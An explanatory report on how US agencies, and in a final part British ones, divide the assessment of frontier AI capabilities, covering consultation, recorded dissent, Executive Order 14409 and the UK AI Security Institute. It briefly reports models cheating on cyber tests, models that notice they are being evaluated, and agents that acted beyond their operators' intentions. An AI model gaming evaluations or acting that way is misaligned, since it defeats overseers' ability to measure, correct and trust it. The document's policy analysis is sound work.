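# How governments assess frontier AI capabilities and which agencies they consult

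## What a government assessment of AI capabilities is, and what it means to be consulted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments want to know what each new model can do, such as whether it would help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen, and how close another country's laboratories are to matching it. A government's judgement on such questions is a capability assessment.

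The term is loose. It covers tests that engineers run on a model, judgements that intelligence analysts reach from incomplete evidence, and decisions that officials take with practical consequences. Different agencies do this work, and they argue over how much say each should have in what the others produce. In the United States six bodies come up constantly. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from June 2026 by a group that places technical specialists in federal offices, covers all of them:

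- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and gives security guidance to sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors.
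- The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, including the three nuclear weapons laboratories.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and sets priorities for their work on foreign AI.
- The National Cyber Director heads a White House office of a few dozen people that coordinates cyber policy.

CAISSI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in autumn 2026. The Commerce Department explains that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, so official pages now write "SI" where most people write "AI". The centre is small, with an allocation of $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff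 at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). ODNI's standing grew in October, when Trump gave its director, Jay Clayton, the job of coordinating federal AI efforts, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### Tests, estimates and decisions

A technical evaluation tests a particular model on set tasks and measures the results. Staff at a testing centre might ask the model to find and exploit a flaw in software, then count how often it succeeds. CAISSI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and other "demonstrable risks", as its parent institute, NIST, calls them in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

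A model's score depends heavily on the test conditions. One condition is elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, time and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out the model's full ability. Another is whether the model still has its safeguards, which are the filters, refusals and access limits that keep dangerous capabilities from users. If a model refuses to write an attack program, evaluators learn that the refusal works but not whether the model could write the program. Developers therefore often give evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI noted in a May 2026 press release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

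Evaluators learn more from a success in such a test than from a failure. A model that breaks into the test network can break into that kind of network, unless it cheated, which is a known problem discussed on CAISI's research blog. A model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Models also increasingly show awareness that they are being evaluated, according to Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a policy memo prompted by an Anthropic model that the company judged too dangerous for public release. Rosen and Covino add that current methods cannot adequately measure what a model is inclined to do or how well its safeguards hold.

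An evaluation usually goes first to the developer, which can still fix problems, and to officials in other agencies. Some evaluations are also made public, mostly those of foreign models. For example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.

Intelligence agencies estimate what the government cannot test directly, such as what a foreign laboratory's unreleased model can do, or whether and how soon a hostile group would use such a model. They may rely on intercepted messages, human sources, published papers and a good deal of inference, and they write mostly for the president and senior security officials. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook for American intelligence analysis, requires analysts to separate evidence from assumption, weigh alternative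 explanations, and keep policy preferences out of their judgements.

They also have to use a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. The full scale has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Confidence is separate and describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. The rules forbid putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst could write that a foreign laboratory has "likely" trained a model with a certain skill, then say in another sentence that confidence is low because the judgement rests on one source.

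A determination is an official decision with consequences. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), has the Director of the NSA determine whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models that month were another determination. An official making a determination can consider test scores and intelligence, but also law, cost and diplomacy, which an analyst is supposed to leave aside. The company concerned has to plan around the decision and agencies have to carry it out, so both read it closely.

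These are easy to confuse. Evaluators may find that a model can write working attack code, analysts may judge that hostile groups are unlikely to benefit from it this year, and an official may leave the model unrestricted, all without contradicting one another. A headline saying that the government found the model either dangerous or safe would be wrong.

### Why no single agency has the whole picture

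The obvious reason to consult other agencies is their expertise. The NSA has one of the government's strongest groups of technical cyber specialists, while CISA works with the civilian agencies and infrastructure operators that would suffer an attack. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have deep knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Grading a model's answer on weapon design requires someone who knows the right answer, and many of the right answers are secret.

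The evidence is also split between classified and unclassified sources. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with companies also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies join its evaluations or comment through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Rosen and Covino would still have ODNI collect classified threat intelligence and CAISI follow industry's risk reports and outside evaluations, but they recommend that ODNI combine the two. Their recommendation implies that nobody was doing this adequately when they wrote.

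The companies have the models. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wanted access to all of them, which implies that it did not already have it. The agency's deputy director would not or could not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme. Companies also tend to use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, and Rosen and Covino suspect that the existing testing agreements cover only models meant for release.

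For example, on 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint warning about encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The three agencies, which have different responsibilities, judged that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

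Freeman and Rossi (2012), two legal scholars who studied how American agencies share responsibilities, doubt that putting all the experts in one agency works. Their main example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled after 2001 from parts of more than forty agencies. Disputes over who was in charge of drug trafficking and immigration control continued inside and around the new department. Merging agencies can turn disputes between them into disputes within the new one, and it may remove useful safeguards, such as a second agency that notices the first one's mistakes. Freeman and Rossi were writing about food safety, finance and border control before anyone tested a frontier AI model, but the difficulty seems much the same. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, took up their analysis in an official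 recommendation that covers consultation among other tools.

### The ladder of participation

When several agencies must take part in an assessment, what each can do if it disagrees depends largely on which one is the lead agency. The lead agency runs the assessment and is responsible for the result. The role of the others can range from receiving a courtesy copy to holding a veto.

At the lowest level, an agency is merely informed of the result. If its officials object, they can telephone, write a memo or complain to the White House. Freeman and Rossi suspect that officials accomplish a great deal through such informal contacts, but these are hard for outsiders to trace, and the lead agency is free to ignore them.

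Consultation is a duty to ask for another body's view before acting, without a duty to follow it. Congress can impose it by statute, and a president can impose it on executive agencies by order. The consulted agency gets to object while the objection can still change something. It gets no right to an answer, and no right to have anyone beyond the lead agency hear what it said. (There is a still weaker form. American pesticide law says that the Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies, which it could presumably have done anyway.)

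Yet the same duty to consult can have very different force depending on the law around it. The Endangered Species Act makes federal agencies consult the wildlife agencies before major actions that might harm protected species. The wildlife agencies formally only advise, but Freeman and Rossi explain that an agency that disregards the advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the consultation can work almost like a veto. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, creates no right that any party can enforce in court, so an official whom the NSA Director consults under it has to rely on persuasion or on the president.

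A recorded dissent goes further, because it puts an agency's disagreement in the assessment itself, where readers will see it. ODNI requires something close to this. Its rule is that significant differences between intelligence bodies should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who use the analysis. The dissenting agency still cannot stop anything, but the person who decides will know of its objection. The rule covers only intelligence agencies, so CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, cannot use it to get a dissent into an NSA document. Pesticide regulation has a similar requirement. When the Agriculture or Health Department comments on a proposed rule within thirty days, the Environmental Protection Agency must publish the comments with its reply.

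Some statutes require the lead agency not just to reply to other agencies' recommendations but to follow them unless it can justify refusing. For example, when the federal energy regulator licenses a hydroelectric dam, it must adopt other agencies' recommendations unless it finds, and explains in writing, that they conflict with its legal duties.

Concurrence is a requirement that another body agree before the lead agency acts. The Interior Secretary, for example, needs the Environmental Protection Agency's concurrence to issue rules on coal-mining waste. An agency with this power can block a decision by withholding its agreement, bargain for changes before agreeing, or delay the decision by responding slowly. Lawmakers can limit such delays by setting a deadline after which silence counts as agreement. In the coastal permit rules of the United States Code, a state that stays silent for six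 months counts as having concurred. A concurrence rule for frontier AI models would need a deadline of days or weeks, because under Executive Order 14409 the government has a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners.

The lead agency has the most influence, much of it before any disagreement arises, because its staff choose the question, set the timetable and write the first draft. If another agency objects, the lead can usually go ahead, subject to any rights the other agency has. But being named lead does not by itself give an agency this influence. In 2006 nine agencies agreed that the Energy Department would lead on permits for power lines across federal land, yet applicants still had to go from one agency to the next until a new agreement in 2009 changed the leads and set up a single shared record.

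### One disagreement at each rung

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A testing centre removes a new model's safeguards and gives it 50 simulated company networks to attack, and it breaks into 30. The centre concludes that the model is dangerous. An intelligence agency concludes that it poses little or no danger, because hostile groups already have tools about as good and the agency thinks the model is unlikely to add much to what they can do in the coming year. A senior official must decide whether to restrict the model's release. In the first four rows below, the testing centre leads and only the intelligence agency's position changes.

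| Intelligence agency's position | What the official sees | What the official may do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The centre's finding of danger, with no sign of another view | Restrict or permit release on that finding; an objection arrives only through informal channels |
| Consulted | The centre's finding, perhaps softened, and perhaps a note that the centre consulted the agency | Decide as before, or think to ask what the agency said |
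| Recorded dissent | Both conclusions, with the reasons for each | Side with either, or ask for work that would narrow the gap |
| Concurrence | A text that both bodies accept, or no finding at all | Act on the agreed text, press for agreement, or wait |
| Lead | The agency's finding of little added danger, with as much of the test data as the agency includes | Permit release on that finding, or ask the centre directly for its results |

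The largest change for the official comes when an agency goes from being consulted to having its dissent recorded. An agency that is only consulted might make its argument to the centre, but the official would never know. When the dissent is recorded, the official sees both arguments and can tell that the two bodies answered different questions. The centre measured what the model can do with its safeguards off, while the agency judged how much that would add to what hostile groups already have. The official could then ask the centre to run the same 50 attacks with the tools those groups use, which would test the agency's main claim.

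Concurrence gives the agency more power but may well give the official less information, because a text that two opponents can both sign is likely to be vague about the point they disagree on. Who benefits from a deadlock depends on what happens if the government does nothing. Where companies may release a model unless an official intervenes, a deadlock means the model is released, and the intelligence agency gets its way by refusing to sign. If release needed official approval, a deadlock would keep the model off the market, as the testing centre wanted.

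## How United States rules divide the work among agencies

Two presidential documents have divided frontier AI assessment among US agencies, and neither lets one agency block another's findings on a model. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum spread testing across several departments and gave a civilian institute a central role. In June 2026 President Trump gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and created a new formal determination about models with advanced cyber capabilities. Three days later he cancelled Biden's memorandum.

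### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) the government's main point of contact for AI developers. The institute was to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models before and after release, and to lead the unclassified part of the testing before release. The tests had to cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly how far a model can act without human direction. The first target was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if the companies cooperated.

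The rules gave tests that depend on secrets to other agencies. The NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to run fast, classified tests of whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was responsible for testing nuclear and radiological risks, even when the tests were unclassified. Its nuclear weapons arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration, was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities the standard version does not show.

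The Department of Homeland Security was not assigned a test of its own, but its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to keep applying the institute's guidance in its work on critical infrastructure. The department was also to supply threat information for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons and help other agencies interpret the results. Those tests did not exist yet, and Biden told the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute to plan them jointly, in consultation with the Defense Department.

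Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, subject to the rules that protect classified information. Once a year the institute had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, on what the tests had found, whether the risks needed fixing, whether the fixes worked, and how good the test methods were. The Energy Department had to send the president a separate annual report on nuclear risk, with a recommendation on whether corrective action was needed. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer.

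Biden limited the institute's role. Agencies could still run their own tests before buying a model, and the institute had no say in whether a military or intelligence agency should use one.

The memorandum set no threshold above which a model entered a restricted class, and it did not require a developer that received a warning to do anything. Its testing provisions also did not cover disagreement between agencies. The institute and the NSA would both have tested cyber capabilities, the institute with unclassified methods and the NSA with classified ones, and they could easily have reached different conclusions. The institute would presumably have had the last word on paper, since it wrote the annual report.

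The scheme also had little time under Biden, who signed the memorandum less than three months before he left office. Even the NSA's deadline fell in February 2025, under Trump. The institute's first annual report would have been due that July, a month after the Commerce Secretary re-established it as CAISI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum along with "associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) confirms the repeal and describes it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. That description seems right, because most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into military and intelligence use quickly, from several suppliers, on terms that stop any company from switching it off.

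On testing, NSPM-11 does not replace the institute's role as main contact, the duty to send it test results, or the annual reports. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, and the text never mentions the department. Trump did not abolish CAISI or cancel its testing agreements with companies, but CAISI lost the presidential instruction that had given it a central role in testing.

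NSPM-11 imposes two duties that bear on capability assessment. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. The NSA Director, acting for the Secretary of War, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before any publication. The requirement for these methods appears in a part of the memorandum about adopting AI, so they probably concern systems the government itself will use more than the dangers of publicly sold models. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain more.

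### The TRAINS taskforce

A month after Biden's memorandum, the AI Safety Institute set up a group to carry out part of it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on 20 November 2024 as Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute took the chair. The founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
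- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency.

By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the new ones. The NSA was the only intelligence agency NIST named among the founders, and ODNI was not on that list.

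Members lend specialists and equipment, develop test methods, and assess risks jointly. They also hold red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Their work covers subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities, a much wider range than Trump's later order.

This kind of participation can matter more than formal consultation because members can raise objections while the test is still being designed. An Energy Department chemist, for example, can point out that a proposed task is too easy or measures the wrong skill. If the department only saw a draft of the finished assessment, acting on the same objection would mean redoing the work, and the lead agency would have a strong reason to ignore it.

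NIST has not described any power for TRAINS to make decisions. The group cannot restrict a release, bind its members to a shared conclusion, or make a company hand over a model. NIST's announcement also gives no procedure for handling a member's disagreement with a joint assessment. If the NSA's specialists and the chair interpret the same results differently, each can report to their own superiors, and the chair can try to persuade the specialists but cannot overrule them.

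The taskforce's formal basis is now uncertain too. NIST presented it as a way of carrying out the 2024 memorandum, and last updated that account on 4 May 2026, a month before Trump cancelled the memorandum. Agencies can share specialists without a presidential memorandum, so the taskforce could well continue. But if a department wants its staff back, the taskforce can no longer cite the president's instruction.

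### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Executive Order 14409 deals with frontier models in section 3, which takes up less than a page of the Federal Register and covers only cyber capabilities. The section does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which Biden had divided among agencies in some detail, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not assign tests for them either.

Trump's order gives the lead to the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA Director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Director of CISA. They had 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury may be included because banks are an obvious target for hackers. The order also puts the department in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds.

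The order makes the three agencies equal leads for both the benchmark and the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reasonably interprets the order as giving each task one lead. It lists the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the framework, and explains that its lists begin with the lead agency.

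The three leads must consult the White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, through the Director of NIST. CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, is part of NIST and has a say in the new test only through that consultation. Energy and ODNI are not named, so they are involved only if they are among the "other agencies" with which the leads coordinate "as appropriate".

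Clause (a) requires the leads to use a classified benchmark to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and to find the point at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that lets evaluators compare models. The clause assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director.

That phrase could be read in two ways. Read strictly, it means setting the threshold, because that is all the previous sentence requires anyone to determine. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes it to mean deciding which AI systems meet the threshold. Clause (b) does not settle the question, since it has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies. The difference may be small in practice, because an agency that sets a secret threshold and knows the secret test has largely decided which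 models pass.

For the determination, the NSA Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Department of War. This list is narrower than the one in the opening sentence. It leaves out Commerce and the Treasury, even though the Treasury is one of the three leads. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the NSA has to consult agencies "from Commerce to Homeland Security to the Treasury", which fairly describes section 3 as a whole but not the determination.

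Suppose a new model scores just below the threshold on the NSA's benchmark, but CAISI tests it with more time and better tools and thinks it belongs above. The NSA Director does not have to consult CAISI. CAISI's staff could take their results to the science adviser or the National Cyber Director, both of whom the NSA Director must consult, and hope that one of them raises the matter. The order does not require anyone to record the disagreement or to report the determination to the president or Congress.

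Breaking Defense pointed out that developers cannot refuse to be benchmarked, even though the framework is voluntary. The government shares the results with them only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The NSA could presumably test any model on public sale, although the model's safeguards would be on.

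Clause (b) sets out what developers can do under the voluntary framework. They can ask whether a model in development would be covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

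In the text, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which could be much earlier than the public release. A developer that planned to give its model to banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 May would hand it to the government around 30 January. Many people have taken the 30 days to mean the month before a model goes on public sale. Fortune (2026), for example, described a review lasting "up to a month before their public release". The clause does not specify which agency would hold the model during the 30 days or who would test it.

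Under **clause (c)**, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers this the most important clause in the order because it rules out an idea then popular in Washington, an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The centre adds that a benchmark able to show when a model has become dangerous is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

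The bar limits only what officials can read into section 3, and does not affect any power they have under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, noted that the clause "does not speak to export controls" and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department then used export controls against two Anthropic models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The order gives Commerce only a consultative role, and no role in the determination, but leaves intact its separate power to restrict a model.

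### How the draft changed

The final text of the order is public, but most of what is known about the debate behind it comes from unnamed people. The debate began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. Early in May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. A few days later, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft order that would not require government approval for new models. So the drafters had decided against licensing, or at least against using that term, several weeks before the order appeared.

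Officials had not settled who would run the reviews. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a contest between three groups: the Commerce Department, which had been building up CAISI's testing partnerships; national security officials, who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release; and aides sympathetic to the industry. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* reported that Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, then deleted the details from its website.

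Administration officials also disagreed over cyber policy. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported for POLITICO that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that a top White House cyber official was responding too slowly to Mythos, a dispute they called a "turf clash". On the eve of the planned signing, Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, cited five sources in reporting that a draft divided the reviews among security and civilian agencies.

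Trump was due to sign the AI security order on Thursday 21 May, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand, when technology executives were already on their way to Washington. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." He told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, but did not say which parts of the draft he disliked. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing POLITICO, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks were among those who had opposed the draft, and that OpenAI had supported it.

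The clearest change between the May draft and the June order was in the time allowed for review. The draft had 90 days, but reports differed on whether this was a maximum or a minimum. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) said companies would submit models "up to 90 days" before release, while SiliconANGLE said "at least 90 days". CyberScoop referred only to a 90-day testing and vetting regime. The order that Trump signed on 2 June sets a maximum of 30 days.

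The cut from 90 days to 30 may be a little smaller than it looks, because the draft's 90 days reportedly ran until a model's release, while the order's 30 days run until the first trusted partners get access. In the example with the banks and power companies, the government would still get the model about three months before the public did. But it is offered only 30 days of access, and four agencies may want to use that time. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could be too short to identify the risks.

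The leads may have changed too. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* cites sources who said that under the May draft, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, would have designed the voluntary framework with developers. In the final order, Cairncross is one of the people the leads consult, and Bessent's department comes first among the leads. A win for Bessent would fit POLITICO's account of the quarrel, but no official has publicly explained the change, and the Daily Signal's sources may have simplified a longer list of names.

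Other parts of the order seem to have stayed the same after the postponement. POLITICO obtained and published the seven-page draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026). A Lawfare analysis quotes the draft's bar on licensing, which is almost word for word the same as the final one. The analysis describes the draft as adding a layer of coordination to CAISI's existing testing. That description fits the signed order less well, since the NSA Director decides and CAISI's parent is only consulted.

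### The framework that the White House will not publish

Government reviews began before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and was limiting the launch "at their request". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites this episode as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only.

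The think tank is a fierce critic of Trump, and one case does not show that a licensing system exists. OpenAI may have been free to refuse the request, but refusing would have been risky because the government had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI's statement attributed the request to the US government without naming an agency, so it is unclear who had judged the model risky or whether the NSA was involved.

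The framework was due on 1 August. A White House official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), and CBS News received the same confirmation (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmark and threshold were due the same day, but they are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA finished them.

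The framework is not classified, but the official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out. By then, several senators had written to the administration to ask.

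It is unclear how much the companies were consulted. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On the morning of a 4 August briefing for companies, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three and Meta had yet to see any details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text.

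What is known of the contents comes from people whom the White House briefed, in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They gave the following account:

- A covered model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are outside it, and it places no restrictions on them once they are released.
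- During the 30 days the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
- Various administration officials take part in the review, and no single office or agency runs it.

Parts of this seem to conflict with Trump's order, which defined covered models by their cyber capabilities alone and made no exception for open ones. If the sources are right, the framework covers more risks than the order but fewer models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) pointed out that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some American developers of open models worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

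The last item on the list matters most for who decides. A review by "various officials" might mean that the NSA makes its determination and several agencies then use the 30 days for their own tests. It could also mean that there is no lead agency, in which case a company or agency that disputed the result would not know whom to approach. The unpublished text may well settle this. Axios' sources also did not know who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments.

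Two later steps did not change the order's division of work. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits, and in October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed deadlines for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal controls.

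### Who leads, who is consulted and who decides

The table follows the official texts and omits unnamed sources' reports about the framework. The rules in the 2024 rows are no longer in force. The memorandum calls most of the cooperation it required "coordination", and its testing provisions do not explain how coordination differs from consultation.

| Task | Lead | Consulted or coordinating | Who decides |
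|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 memorandum** | | | |
| Unclassified tests before release (cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy) | Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | Relevant agencies, in coordination | No determination; the institute reports to the president and warns developers |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA | AI Safety Institute, in coordination | No determination; results go to the institute |
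| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy | AI Safety Institute and NSA, in coordination | No determination; Energy recommends corrective action to the president |
| Plan for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Defense and other agencies, in consultation | No determination; the plan goes to the national security adviser |
| **2026 order** | | | |
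| Classified cyber benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, and Commerce through NIST | The three leads |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA Director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA Director, others in the Department of War | NSA Director |
| Voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Same as for the benchmark | The leads design it with developers, who choose whether to take part |
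| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and "the Federal Government" | None named | Not specified |
| Public release | Developer | None required | Developer, unless officials use a power from another law |

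## How the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and Japan organise assessment

Britain has a large team of government testers but no law requiring companies to give them access to models. The European Union has such a law, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had used its power to test a model. China requires companies to assess AI services before public release, mainly to check the services' content. Japan relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation from companies.

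### The United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The government set it up in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff.

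In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed UK AISI and where many descriptions still place it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting civil servants to use AI, so the same department now promotes AI and tests it for danger.

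The institute's main security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The NCSC has been advising UK AISI on the security of its test environments. UK AISI needed the advice because it was one of the organisations whose AI agents did things in the summer of 2026 that their operators had not intended. It stopped the relevant work, investigated, and published the results. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that UK AISI would also supply evidence while ministers consider whether UK cyber security rules need changing to cover autonomous AI.

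Other security bodies take part too. Startups Magazine reported that when the UK government gave the AI Security Institute its current name in 2025, it announced a criminal misuse team that would do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute has also described running exercises and briefings with "national security partners and across government" to help teams plan for new capabilities.

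This cooperation rests on habit and agreement. No statute requires UK AISI to consult the NCSC before it reports on a model's cyber capabilities, and the government's public descriptions don't mention any right for the NCSC to record a dissent or withhold agreement, though the two may have private rules for this. Ministers also receive intelligence estimates from the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which is also in the Cabinet Office, but the government has not explained how anyone would reconcile an estimate with a UK AISI test result that contradicted it.

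#### How findings reach ministers

Findings can reach ministers by several routes. Narayan attends cabinet, speaks for the government on AI in Parliament, and works with the Security Minister on what the summer's incidents mean for cyber security. An AI Taskforce, chaired by the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, also reports to Narayan and to the head of the civil service, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026).

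Personal connections probably matter as much as formal structure. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could explain to the prime minister the tests she had helped to run. She then became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

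The institute's directors can also write directly to the prime minister, as they did on 29 November in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham cited the letter before a committee of MPs the next day and had it published that afternoon. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a conclusion the directors called highly uncertain. Burnham also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

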